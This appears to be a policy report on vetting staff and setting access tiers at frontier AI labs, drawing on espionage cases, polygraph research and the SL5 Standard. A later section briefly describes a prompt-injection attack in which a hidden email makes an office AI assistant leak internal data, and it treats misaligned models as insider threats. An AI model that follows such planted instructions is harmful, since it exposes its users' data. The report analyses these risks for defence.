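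Herbig and Wiskoff conclude that very few people apply for access to secrets intending to spy, but don't give a number. The closest figure comes from Project Slammer, in which psychologists and counterintelligence specialists interviewed convicted spies in prison. Fischer reports in *Espionage* that none of the 30 interviewed by the early 1990s had entered a position of trust intending to commit espionage. That figure may be too low, since prisoners may prefer to remember themselves as loyal people who went wrong, but it fits Martin and Mercer's broader judgment that deliberate infiltration is the less common pattern.

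Some spies, though, are already working for a foreign government when they are hired. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Rita Velazquez in 1983, while she was a graduate student, and she recruited a fellow student, Ana Belen Montes. Montes rose to be the top official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency and reported to Havana for 17 years. Infiltrators may be a small share of known spies but account for a larger share of the damage.

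Most of the others had some reason to change their minds. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 27% had gone through a personal upheaval, such as a divorce, a death or a new affair, in the months before they first tried to spy. They treat this figure with caution because most people have some upheaval in any eight-month period. Herbig found money problems more often, with a third of the 209 reportedly having trouble with debt. She also found that 10% had marital problems and 10% had begun an extramarital affair, though some people belong to more than one of these groups. Herbig describes a common pattern in which pressure builds for months until a smaller event, perhaps one more bill from a divorce lawyer, makes espionage look like the way out.

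Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer who worked on stealth technology at Northrop, fits this pattern. His marriage failed, his debts grew, and the five-year reinvestigation for his clearance was approaching. He feared that investigators would find the debts and he would lose his job, so he offered documents to the Soviet Union. The FBI intercepted him, and a court gave him two life terms.

Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant in Berlin with SCI access, was in distress as a gay man in a service hostile to him, and he asked his supervisors to take his clearance away. They would have had trouble replacing him, so they recommended counseling and left him in the job. East German agents offered him the acceptance he wanted, and he supplied them with secrets for six years. His supervisors failed to act on a warning, and a more thorough investigation at hiring wouldn't have prevented that.

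Reinvestigations also had a poor record. At least six of the 150 obtained or kept clearances while they were already spying. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reviews of his Top Secret clearance during the seven years he sold documents, despite a lavish lifestyle that he explained with conflicting stories. In another case, a reinvestigation cut off a spy's access without detecting his spying. David Boone, an Army codebreaker, had volunteered to the Soviets in 1988. Investigators noticed his debts in 1990 and revoked his access, and he resigned the next year. Nobody suspected him of spying until 1998.

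Vetting also can't screen out people it doesn't cover. Of the 67 spies in Herbig's study who began spying after 1989, 43% held no clearance when they started. They relied on accomplices, memory, theft, or unclassified information.

### Why warning signs predict so little

Looking back at the spies in their study, Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% had shown at least one behavior or condition that the adjudicative guidelines treat as a concern. The most common was a foreign attachment (44%), followed by debts (39%), illegal drug use (27%) and heavy drinking (27%). John Walker, who sold Navy codes to the Soviets for 17 years, had burglary convictions before he enlisted.

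To use such signs for prediction, an adjudicator would also need to know how common they are among people who don't spy. Herbig and Wiskoff had no such figure and say that the signs alone cannot predict espionage. Many loyal people have debts, drink too much or have relatives abroad.

*Treason 101*, by Fischer, found that 39% of 148 American spies had foreign relatives, a higher share than among cleared staff generally. Among spies whom a foreign service had recruited, the figure was 70%. Yet in most cases the relative played no part in the recruitment, and most of the relatives were in or from friendly countries. An investigator who simply treated relatives abroad as a danger sign would usually misunderstand how they were connected to the spying.

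The data don't support some older beliefs about who would spy. Security officials long regarded gay people as easy targets for blackmail, for example. Fischer's figures include six gay offenders out of 148, and sexual orientation is not known to have been a significant factor in any of the cases. SEAD-4 now forbids discrimination based on sexual orientation. An AI company writing its own criteria could make similar mistakes, and would have far fewer cases from which to discover them.

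Motives have also shifted toward ones that leave fewer records. Money was a motive for 45% of those who began spying in the 1980s but 28% of those who began later, according to Herbig. Divided loyalties came second in the later group, at 22%. A credit check can reveal that someone needs money, but no similar check reveals a gradual change of allegiance or a growing grievance against an employer. Martin and Mercer write that practitioners are still struggling to find valid and reliable predictors of insider risk, and that even traits such as narcissism and psychopathy are associated with only a slightly higher risk.

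### Ames and Snowden

Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than twenty years when he offered his services to the Soviet embassy in Washington in April 1985. He was short of money and going through a divorce. The secrets he sold exposed Soviet officials who were working for the United States, and the Soviet government executed at least ten of them. Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. In 1989 he bought a house for $540,000 in cash, and a colleague reported his spending to the CIA. The FBI did not arrest him until February 1994. Ames was one of the best-paid American spies. Herbig and Wiskoff count only four in half a century who may have received $1 million or more.

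Ames's case is strong evidence against the polygraph and the CIA's use of its information, but weaker evidence against vetting as a whole. No check when he joined in 1962 could have found a crime he would commit in 1985. Monitoring for unexplained wealth could have raised the alarm five years before his arrest, though someone would have had to follow it up. Reports of unexplained wealth are also fairly common, appearing in 21% of the cases Herbig studied.

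Edward Snowden's case is harder to fit to any of the guidelines. In June 2013, while he was a contractor with a high-level clearance at the National Security Agency, newspapers began publishing surveillance documents he had given them. A private firm had reinvestigated him for the government in 2011, and officials later found fault with its work. But as far as is publicly known, he was not in debt or working for a foreign service. He said that he objected to what the agency was doing, and that he had considered exposing secrets some years earlier, while at the CIA, but decided against it. An investigator could probably have learned this only from Snowden himself.

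Snowden also said that he took his last job, at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, because it offered access to more material. He was already a trusted insider, and his existing clearance made the move easier. Vetting people only at hiring misses this risk, which also exists inside a large AI company, where a researcher may ask to join a more sensitive team for reasons nobody examines. The NSA's best-known response was a two-person rule for system administrators.

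### What the polygraph studies found

US law bars most private employers from screening staff with polygraphs. Polygraph research is still useful, because scientists have measured the polygraph's accuracy and nobody has done the same for background investigations.

A polygraph records bodily signs such as heart rate during questioning, and an examiner uses changes in them to judge whether the person is lying. The National Research Council reviewed the evidence in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which the US government commissioned with a particular interest in security screening. The council based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies, most of which used mock crimes. When people untrained in beating the test were questioned about a specific incident, polygraphs distinguished lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". However, the council called the evidence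 as a whole "scanty and scientifically weak".

Screening is harder than investigating a known incident. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer, but "Have you ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person?" may worry an honest employee who once said too much at dinner. In pre-employment screening, the examiner must also infer future conduct from past conduct of a different kind, such as drug use. The council found only one field study directly relevant to this kind of screening, and it was flawed.

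To illustrate polygraph screening, the National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was generous, since the median in the laboratory data it examined was 0.86, and the council thought real screening was less accurate than that. If examiners set the test to catch 80% of the spies, 1,606 people would fail, and 1,598 of them would be innocent. If they set it to fail very few innocent people, only 41 people would fail, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass.

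The council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees. In its view, a failed test should at most trigger further investigation, and no one should lose a job because of the test alone. It also worried that major adversaries could train their agents to beat the test. Cuba gave Montes and Velazquez practice polygraphs during their training in 1985. Congress told the Department of Energy to revise its program in light of the council's work, but the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding polygraph screening to ending it.

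### The arithmetic of rare insiders

The same difficulty affects any screen for something rare, including a background investigation. A hypothetical AI company has 5,000 staff, 5 of whom are malicious insiders. Its screen catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, which would be excellent by the standards of the evidence above.

The screen flags 4 of the 5 insiders. It also flags 10% of the 4,995 innocent employees, or about 500 people. Of the roughly 504 people flagged, the share who are malicious is

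4 ÷ (4 + 499.5) ≈ 0.8%

or about one in 126. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose a tenth of its staff and still employ one of the insiders.

| Screen | People screened | Insiders caught | Innocent people flagged | Insiders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph set to catch most spies | 10,000 | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Polygraph set to spare the innocent | 10,000 | 2 | 39 | 8 |
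| Invented AI company | 5,000 | 4 | About 500 | 1 |

Because malicious insiders are rare, a screen that catches 80% of them would have to flag fewer than one innocent employee in a thousand for even half of the people it flags to be guilty. Nothing in the research on spies suggests that any known set of warning signs is nearly that accurate. PERSEREC's 80% resembles a catch rate, but the calculation also depends on a matching figure for loyal staff, and none exists.

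The invented company's rate of one malicious insider per thousand employees may be too high. Herbig and Wiskoff count 35 Americans known to have been spying or trying to in 1985, the peak year, when the Pentagon had cleared about 4.3 million people. That is roughly one in 120,000, although some of the 35 had no clearance and other spies surely escaped notice. The true number would have to be about a hundred times higher to approach the invented company's rate. People who would take files to a competitor are presumably more common than spies, so the calculation would come out somewhat better for ordinary trade-secret theft.

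About 4,496 employees pass the screen, including one insider. The chance that any one of them is an insider is therefore about one in 4,500, down from one in 1,000, which is a real improvement for a company choosing a small group for its most dangerous work. The screen also excludes many trustworthy people, but a company can accept that more easily when it is filling 50 posts than when it is deciding whom to employ.

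### What defenders of vetting reply

People who run vetting programs would object that they don't treat a flag as a finding of guilt. An employee flagged for large debts does have large debts, so the flag isn't false. The employer can offer financial help, temporarily limit the person's access or monitor the problem, much as SEAD-4 allows approval with an exception for a risk that an agency can manage. Boone's case suggests that these measures can work even when nobody suspects the crime.

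This is a good reply, but it changes the purpose of vetting to managing vulnerability. A program that finds debts and foreign ties should then be judged by whether fewer vulnerable people go on to do harm. It also needs staff to be candid about their troubles. Herbig and Wiskoff report that employees distrusted the confidentiality of government assistance programs, which undercut hopes that they would get help before a crisis. Cavanagh hid his debts because he thought he would lose his job if he disclosed them.

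Defenders of vetting also point out that it can be combined with other checks. If the invented company gave its 504 flagged employees a second, independent test that was equally accurate, about 53 would fail both. Three of them would be insiders, so one in 17 would be malicious. A third such test would leave about 8 people, roughly one in three of them malicious, but by then the company would have mistakenly cleared nearly half of the insiders.

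In practice, screening tests are seldom independent. A divorce can damage someone's credit, produce worrying remarks in an interview and make them nervous on a polygraph, so three warning signs may amount to one piece of evidence. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine tests in sequence, as doctors do, but found no serious studies of this approach in security screening. Doctors can usually follow a doubtful result with a more accurate test, but there is no such test to follow a polygraph.

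Vetting probably works better alongside other kinds of control. If only 200 people can use a company's most dangerous models, the same screen flags about 20 of them, few enough for investigators to examine each case properly. Colleagues can also supply evidence that no database holds. Michael Allen, a civilian clerk for the Navy in the Philippines, went to prison after coworkers reported his constant photocopying, free spending and boasts about foreign agents. But colleagues often ignore suspicious behavior. Carney recalled two occasions when people walked in while he was photographing documents, apologized for disturbing him and left.

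### Whether vetting deters

The remaining argument for vetting is that it discourages some people, including spies, from applying and discourages others from misbehaving once they have access. This could be its largest benefit, but it is the hardest to measure because nobody can count the people who were deterred.

Despite its low opinion of the polygraph's accuracy, the National Research Council thought that polygraph screening probably deters some violations, discourages some bad applicants and leads people to admit things. It based this on field reports and indirect scientific evidence, not on direct measurement. It argued that these benefits come from people's belief that the test works, whether or not it does. A company that relied on this belief would have an interest in keeping its staff misinformed. The council also warned that managers may come to share the belief and relax their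 other precautions.

Martin and Mercer describe deterrence as making would-be insiders feel vulnerable to detection, and note that some organizations run communications campaigns to do this. They give no figures for how well this works, and call the evidence on the causes of insider risk generally flimsy.

Historical trends don't settle the question either. The number of known active American spies fell after 1985, but the Pentagon also halved the number of people it cleared between 1985 and 2000, and the Soviet Union, the main buyer, collapsed in 1991. Heavy coverage of arrests might have frightened potential spies, though Herbig and Wiskoff wonder whether stories about lucrative cases such as Walker's encouraged them instead. Cavanagh's case suggests that vetting itself can encourage spying, since an approaching reinvestigation was part of what pushed him to do it.

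The finding that few spies joined intending to spy has two possible explanations. Infiltration may be rare, in which case screening applicants prevents little. Or the prospect of an investigation may deter infiltrators from applying to agencies that conduct one, in which case an AI company that asks much less of its applicants can't assume it would attract so few infiltrators.

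## Access tiers for laboratory staff

Access tiers are a way to decide which staff can use a company's most dangerous models, so that it can focus its vetting on them. A company that vets everyone equally spends most of its effort on people who could do little damage. The hypothetical company had far fewer false alarms to investigate when it screened only the 200 people who could use its most dangerous models.

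Access tiers should match the scrutiny staff receive to the harm their positions make possible. Rank and job title are poor guides to that harm. A junior systems administrator who can copy the model weights needs closer vetting than a vice-president of sales who can see nothing more sensitive than a price list.

US agencies have a routine for applying this principle. According to the Department of Commerce's *Position Sensitivity*, the hiring manager describes a job's duties in a standard automated tool, and the department validates the result before it determines how deep the investigation goes. The Marine Corps' *Position Designation Decision Form* records the job's title and grade but awards points for public trust, fiduciary responsibilities, importance to the program, authority over it, and the supervision the jobholder receives. Rank affects the score only indirectly, because senior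 people usually have more authority and less supervision.

An AI company needs its own list of harms. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert offer a starting point in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026). Their report for RUSI, a British security think tank, drew on 39 experts and received funding from Google. It concerns outside evaluators, but most of its reasoning applies equally to staff. They consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, because it allows someone to plant a backdoor or remove safeguards. They rate querying a model and seeing evaluation results as the least risky overall. They give mostly middling ratings to access to the servers that run the model, but consider it the hardest kind to detect and revoke.

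These ratings compare kinds of access and do not account for differences between models. Chatting with a helpful-only model that is expert in virology could easily be more dangerous than reading the weights of a small, obsolete one, so tiers should depend on the model as well as the permission.

### The Sensitivity Levels

The most detailed tiers for AI staff come from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that began work in March 2025 and aims to make RAND's highest security level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, wrote the tiers as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. They thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief for contributing, but caution that the acknowledgement does not imply endorsement.

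A company using the standard first decides which of its models are "covered", meaning capable enough to need SL5 protection. It then gives every position a Sensitivity Level from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the position's access to covered models and to security-critical infrastructure. SenL-1 and SenL-2 carry the same obligations, which become stricter from SenL-3 upward.

| Level | Access | Vetting | Added obligations |
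|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary corporate access | "Private SF-86"; rescreening every 18 months | Nondisclosure agreement; consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Intermediate | "Private SF-86" | None beyond SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Intermediate | "Private SF-86" | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Intermediate | Adds interviews with the employee and references | Reporting travel; acknowledging dual authorization |
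| SenL-5 | Custody of model weights, in compartments | As SenL-4, with rescreening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

The standard describes access only at the top and bottom of the scale and leaves exact definitions to a separate framework document from November 2025. Monitoring increases with level. At the two lowest levels, the company periodically checks criminal records and audits accounts. At SenL-5, it closely watches what custodians do on the systems in their compartments.

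The "Private SF-86" is a long disclosure form modeled on the government's questionnaire. The company checks the answers against sources that private employers can lawfully use. Everyone fills it in, including people at SenL-1. This fits poorly with the principle of matching scrutiny to harm, because a recruiter discloses as much on the form as a custodian of the weights. The company would also hold a file on every employee's background, which would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services.

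The rescreening intervals are also similar. Over ten years, a custodian would be rescreened nine times and a recruiter six. Both intervals are far shorter than the one the US government used to apply to cleared staff. Under the standard, a company also rescreens anyone who moves to a higher-level job or whose monitoring turns up something worrying.

The standard's physical rules cause more trouble. Staff must train and use covered models on a network with no outside connection, and every machine on that network must sit in a "Red Zone", a hardened space built much like the rooms where intelligence agencies handle secrets. Only people at SenL-5 may be in a Red Zone without an escort, and they must be there in pairs. A SenL-4 researcher who works with a covered model every day would seem to need a SenL-5 escort every day. The company could promote its researchers to SenL-5 instead, but then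 a tier meant for a few custodians would contain much of the research staff.

The tiers are still changing. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still lists the standard as version 0.1, updated on 4 June 2026. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, which appears to be a working draft of the updated rule, keeps the five levels and the rescreening intervals but no longer mentions the Private SF-86 or the interviews. It calls vetting at the highest tiers "an active area of research" and lists a government partnership as an alternative to the SenL scheme. It also ties vetting to unescorted access to the "Weight Enclaves", the inner parts of the network that hold the weights, possibly to narrow the escort problem. MATS's recruitment page for research fellows, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, lists the next version of the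 standard among the work still to be done.

Luis Cosio, one of the standard's authors, described the levels somewhat differently on the forum Hacker News in January 2026, posting as luiscosio. He explained SenL as a system of labels for a company's assets, such as weights, training data, evaluation sets and tools for AI agents. Each label determines who can use the asset, where it can run and what logging it needs. The standard instead attaches levels to jobs. The two descriptions are compatible, since a job's level could follow from the most sensitive asset its holder can use, but the difference matters when a model changes and the job doesn't.

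### Three bands instead of five levels

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, from July 2026, outlines a much simpler set of tiers. It covers the employment of foreign nationals under US export law, but its tiers depend on access and would work for any employee.

Most staff need only "status and list screening", a check of their immigration status and of whether their names appear on government lists of restricted people. The middle tier is for employees who query unreleased models or run evaluations related to cyberattacks or to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company reviews these employees' "substantive contacts" with countries of concern, a test it can take from arms export rules. The review covers regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business and financial ties there, and any other conduct suggesting that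 the employee might pass technology on.

The top band contains the few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. The company would judge them by an adapted version of SEAD-4, the government's guidelines for clearance decisions, using a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

A manager could place most employees in one of these bands in about a minute, which is very useful in a company that reorganizes every few months. But the middle band is too broad. It includes both an intern who asks an unreleased model to fix some code and a virologist who asks a helpful-only model how to make a pathogen spread.

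### Placing six roles

Suppose a frontier developer has one unreleased model, which it has designated as covered, and a helpful-only version of that model for testing. The SenL placements below are estimates because the standard describes the middle levels mainly by the obligations they carry.

| Role | Assumed access | SL5 Standard | Three bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Applicant files only | SenL-1 | Bottom |
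| Product engineer | Unreleased model, through a chat or coding interface | SenL-2 or SenL-3 | Middle |
| Alignment researcher | Model internals, including fine-tuning | SenL-4 or SenL-5 | Top |
| Biology evaluator | Helpful-only version, through a chat interface | SenL-3 or SenL-4 | Middle |
| Cluster administrator | Servers that hold the weights | SenL-5 | Top |
| Chief executive | Unreleased model, through a chat interface | SenL-2 or SenL-3 | Middle |

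Both schemes put the recruiter in the lowest tier, but they differ on what screening that tier requires, and this may be their most expensive difference. Just Security would have the company check a name against some lists. The March version of the SL5 Standard would have it collect and verify a long personal history, then rescreen the recruiter every 18 months. A company of 5,000 would have to do at least 3,300 rescreenings a year, or about 13 every working day. If each one wrongly flagged a tenth of innocent employees, as the invented company's screen did, investigators would have about 330 false alarms a year, many of them about people with no access to any sensitive model.

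Both schemes base their tiers on access to models, so neither accounts for the harm a recruiter could do by helping someone with a false identity get hired.

Product engineers are harder to place under both Just Security's bands and the SL5 Standard. If heavy coding with unreleased models is normal, as it is at Anthropic, Just Security's middle band would include nearly every engineer in the company. The SL5 Standard would require the same engineers to work in Red Zones. A developer that found this unacceptable could give product engineers the best released model and reserve the covered model for research. Product teams would then have a weaker model, though it is the same one customers use.

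How much vetting an alignment researcher needs depends on what they can do with the model, which a job title doesn't reveal. Someone who can fine-tune a model can usually train its refusals away, which puts them in Just Security's top band. A colleague who only studies the model's internal activity, and can't copy the weights or alter anything, would be in the middle band. The SL5 Standard requires research on a model's internals to run inside a Weight Enclave, which accepts only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and which allows no interactive programming. A researcher could submit experiments without handling the weights. This limits what they could do alone and so reduces the vetting they need, which means SenL-4 might be enough.

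Both schemes probably place the biology evaluator too low. Just Security reserves its top band for people who can disable safeguards, but this evaluator works with a model whose safeguards a colleague has already disabled. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect, mainly because a thief could use them to build an imitation of the model. They are less concerned with an employee who wants the dangerous answer itself. By the federal standard for jobs involving dangerous pathogens, an evaluator working alone with a capable helpful-only model belongs near the top of any scale. An evaluator who could only run an approved list of questions could reasonably stay in the middle.

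A reader of Cosio's post also objected that securing weights achieves little when attackers can access a model's abilities by querying it. Cosio agreed that this was a reason to stop assuming unrestricted queries. He said the team was prototyping gateways that pass very little data, but he didn't think they were practical for today's models.

The two schemes give the same result for the cluster administrator, whose job comes with the ability to copy weights and start large computing jobs. Neither accounts for the power of the chief executive, who has about as much direct access as a product engineer but can waive rules, dismiss anyone who objects, and order an administrator to grant access. The US government uses a second scale for this sort of power. Under the regulations on eCFR, a position with a national security sensitivity level must also receive a separate risk designation, and the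 Marine Corps form gives points for authority. An AI company could likewise score the power to grant access or overrule security staff, which would put the chief executive in the top tier even if they never used the model.

### Permissions that outgrow the job

Both schemes place a junior engineer with administrator rights in the top tier with the cluster administrator, but the company may not know that the engineer has those rights. Engineers get extra permissions to fix an urgent fault, or inherit them from a colleague who has moved teams, and nobody removes them. Under the SL5 Standard, a company reviews each position every year and whenever its duties or access requirements change significantly, but a password lent during an outage is unlikely to trigger a review.

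A company could calculate each person's tier from the permissions recorded in its computer systems instead of from job descriptions. If a new permission would move an engineer into a higher tier, the system could block it until the vetting is complete, or grant it for only an hour.

Removing access rights will often be better than vetting the engineer. For a 23-year-old, a questionnaire that covers the past seven to ten years reaches back into high school, and someone that young has had little time to accumulate debts, foreign business or former employers. The Marine Corps form also takes supervision into account, and junior employees normally have plenty of it, but a manager who reviews an engineer's work after the weights have been copied can't undo the copy.

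### Outside evaluators

Developers also give access to people they don't employ, such as researchers at the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, who test models for dangerous abilities before release. Hurel and colleagues sort this access into three levels. Black-box evaluators can only query a model, grey-box evaluators also see some of its internal workings, and white-box evaluators get the weights, architecture and training data. Hurel and colleagues warn against treating black-box access as safe, because someone with enough queries might train an imitation of the model or find reliable ways around its safeguards.

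An evaluator's tier could follow the same principle as an employee's, so a tester with white-box access would need the same vetting as a weight custodian, even on a three-week contract. Thiergart and colleagues partly apply this principle by having companies assign Sensitivity Levels to the staff of outside developers who work on the companies' systems, and by requiring escorts for vendors in Red Zones. But the AI developer doesn't manage these people day to day and can't easily watch for changes in their lives or conduct. Vetting an individual also doesn't secure the evaluator's employer. Hurel and colleagues recommend that a developer assess the employer's security before granting any access.

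The developer should put particular emphasis on ending access promptly. Credentials should expire automatically, and the developer should look for dormant evaluation accounts and go through a checklist when a contract ends. Approving users achieves little if the developer can't control copies of the model. In 2023, for example, Meta distributed LLaMA, then a new model, to approved researchers, and the complete weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

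Stricter vetting has a drawback for evaluators that it doesn't have for employees. Part of an evaluator's job is to find faults that the developer would prefer not to have, and a developer that decides who is trustworthy enough to look can turn away its most persistent critics. Hurel and colleagues make developers and evaluators jointly responsible for vetting, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A government institute or another outside body would be a better choice to do the vetting, provided the developer had to accept the result.

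### Access before the vetting is finished

New employees, and especially their managers, want work to start before the checks are complete. The SL5 Standard permits provisional access, as US agencies do with interim clearances, if the company adds "compensating controls", but it leaves the details to the framework document. Reasonable controls would include limiting the employee to an older model, providing a supervised account that can't export anything, and requiring a colleague's approval for any change to a model. A fixed end date matters most, because provisional access that continues until someone remembers to review it in effect removes the tier's vetting requirement.

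When a company adopts access tiers, none of its existing staff will have been vetted under the new rules, not even those who already have access to the weights. They would account for most of the vetting in the first year. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. If 300 people needed the two highest levels, and investigators interviewed each of them and three references, they would have to do 1,200 interviews in about 125 working days, or nearly ten a day. A developer would have to start vetting long before the decision, or let many of the staff with the most access work provisionally for months.

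Interviewing the people with the most dangerous permissions first would help. Reviewing permissions before the interviews would also help, because some of the 300 would turn out not to need theirs, and the company could skip interviewing them.

### AI agents with an employee's permissions

When an employee tells an AI agent to reorganize a code repository, the agent usually works through the employee's account and can open whatever the employee can. The company has vetted the employee, but it can't vet the agent in the same way because an agent has no relatives, debts or former managers to ask about. Stix and colleagues include AI systems, as well as people, among those that might have privileged access to a company's internal models.

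An agent can also follow someone else's instructions. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. According to Hurel and colleagues, an outsider could send an email with hidden instructions that would make Copilot leak private internal data. An agent working for a weight custodian might likewise follow instructions it finds in a web page or file, and the weights could leak through a custodian who had passed every interview.

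Some companies give an agent its own broad permissions and let everyone use it, which is also risky because an employee in a low tier can ask it for things they couldn't open themselves. In the OpenAI recorder case, the engineer allegedly used a staff AI tool to look up executives' travel. Whatever that tool's permissions were, an agent that answers questions about the whole company needs to check the tier of the person asking.

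A laboratory can handle both situations by giving the agent only those permissions that the employee has and the task requires. An agent tidying code for a custodian would get access to the code and nothing else. Any agents it started would get the same permissions or fewer, and the logs would record both the agent and the person responsible for it. This rule is tedious to apply because people often can't tell in advance what a long task will need, and an agent that stops every few minutes to ask for permission isn't much use.

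When AI models write and run research experiments, the SL5 Standard requires the experiments to run in confined environments with limited privileges, outside the Weight Enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues regard a misaligned model as a distinct kind of insider but leave measures aimed specifically at that threat to later versions of the standard. They expect many of their defenses against states to work against a misaligned model too, which is plausible for sealed networks and limits on outgoing data but much less so for interviews and disclosure forms.

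### When the model changes

A tier can become too generous without anyone changing jobs or gaining a permission. Suppose a company allows everyone in its middle tier to query unreleased models, and then trains one that is far better at designing pathogens. Those people can now do much more harm with the same permissions. Under the SL5 Standard, this might go unnoticed for up to a year, because reviews happen on a schedule or when a person's duties or access change.

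Cosio's description of levels as labels on assets works better here. The company would put a higher label on the new model, and anyone below the matching tier would lose access to it but keep the old one. Most would notice only that the new model was missing from a menu. Those who needed it for their work would first need deeper vetting.

The company would still have to choose which improvements raise a model's label. A label based on a general capability index would hardly have changed for Anthropic's "Model 2", whose larger lead was in AI research. Separate thresholds for biology, hacking and AI research would be more sensitive, as would raising the label automatically whenever someone removes a safeguard.

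A new model also needs a label before anyone knows how capable it is. Evaluators have to use the model to find out, and models improve during training, so a later version may be harmful even if an earlier one was not. The cautious approach is to start every new model at the highest label and lower it as results come in. This makes the first weeks slow for staff outside the top tier, who are often the keenest to try the model. Labels should also come down when a comparable model goes on sale, since an employee then gains little from having the internal one. Otherwise the top tier would keep growing, and the company would continue vetting people for access to capabilities that anyone can buy.

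## Need-to-know and the division of research into compartments

Two people in the same access tier may have no reason to see each other's work. If everyone in the top tier can open everything in it, one dishonest employee or one stolen password exposes it all.

Classified programs decide separately whether a person is eligible for access and whether that person needs particular information. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows access to classified information only if an agency has found the person eligible, the person has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person needs the particular information for official work. A clearance meets only the first of these conditions. More than a million Americans hold Top Secret clearances, but hardly any of them could get the plans for a new submarine on request. Whoever already controls the information usually decides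 whether a colleague needs it.

The decision to grant access is more formal for Sensitive Compartmented Information and for "special access programs", which cover some of the most closely guarded military projects. Each compartment has a codeword and a list of members. An official approves each new member, briefs them on the rules ("reads them in") and has them sign a further agreement. When members change jobs, they lose access to the compartment but can keep their clearance.

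### The dispute at Los Alamos

In June 1940, before the American atomic program had a bomb laboratory, the committee in charge of uranium research came under rules that required strict compartmentalization and a clearance for every employee, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who took over the project in 1942, thought people should know only what their own jobs required. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)* recounts that a young chemist at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, could refer to the metal only as "Tuballoy", under threat of imprisonment. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, notes that Groves considered the scientists' work crucial but only one of the project's many components. That may be why he saw little need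 for most of them to know about the whole project.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wanted his scientists to talk to one another, so he held a weekly colloquium on problems from across the laboratory. Groves disliked the colloquium but tolerated it. Oppenheimer's deputy, Edward Condon, resigned after about six weeks, largely over the security rules. Scientists inside Los Alamos could talk fairly openly, while guards, fences and censored mail closed the laboratory to outsiders.

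Richard Feynman's recollections support Oppenheimer's approach. Before Los Alamos opened, his team at Princeton sent him to Chicago to learn what each research group was working on. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalls suggesting a different method to one scientist, who then took half an hour to solve a problem his group had worked on for three months. Feynman was a practiced storyteller, but a newcomer who had heard about everyone's problems could plausibly see something the specialists had missed.

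Feynman's story about Oak Ridge is more worrying. Officers there knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed, but not that water slows neutrons and makes a much smaller amount dangerous. The plant was handling uranium in solution, and the workers didn't know what the uranium was for. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain. The chemistry blog Chemjobber (2013) quotes his argument that the staff could not "obey a bunch of rules unless they understand how it works", and the Army let him tell them. The National Park Service confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge.

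Openness also carried a risk. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in Feynman's division, could attend the colloquium, and in 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Compartments might have limited what he knew, but he worked on the bomb's implosion himself, so they couldn't have kept much of the most damaging material from him.

Compartments also could not limit Oppenheimer, who as director had to see everything. In June 1943 an Army investigator reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". Groves ordered his clearance the next month, calling him essential to the project.

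### Sharing after 2001, and the leaks that followed

By March 2000 the CIA had learned that Nawaf al-Hazmi, later one of the September 11 hijackers, had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put him on a watchlist until August 2001. In 2004 the commission that investigated the attacks urged intelligence agencies to replace a culture of "need to know" with one of "need to share", and agencies opened more of their databases to one another. The State Department, for example, made many of its diplomatic cables available on a classified network that the military also used.

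Chelsea Manning used that network as an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq. In 2010 she gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 cables and several hundred thousand military reports. Her work concerned Iraq, but she could read cables from embassies worldwide. Limiting analysts to their own region would have greatly reduced the leak, though an analyst tracking foreign fighters would sometimes have needed an exception. The State Department soon took its cables off the network.

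The case of Jack Teixeira shows that a need-to-know rule achieves little without enforcement. Teixeira maintained computer systems for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts and, like Edward Snowden, did not need to read the classified material on the systems to do his job. He posted secret documents to an online chat group until his arrest in April 2023. Supervisors had caught him taking notes on intelligence and told him to stop, but left his access in place. The unit also gave its technical staff intelligence briefings so that they would understand the mission they supported. The Air Force's inspector general later found that these briefings went beyond what the staff needed and made it unclear who needed to know what.

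Agencies can usually trace a leak to a person and a date, but they learn how too much secrecy harmed them only if someone reconstructs a disaster afterward, as the commission did. A company's security team will have the same problem, because it can count leaked documents but not the discoveries two research groups would have made if they had talked.

### Why insights are harder to confine than weights

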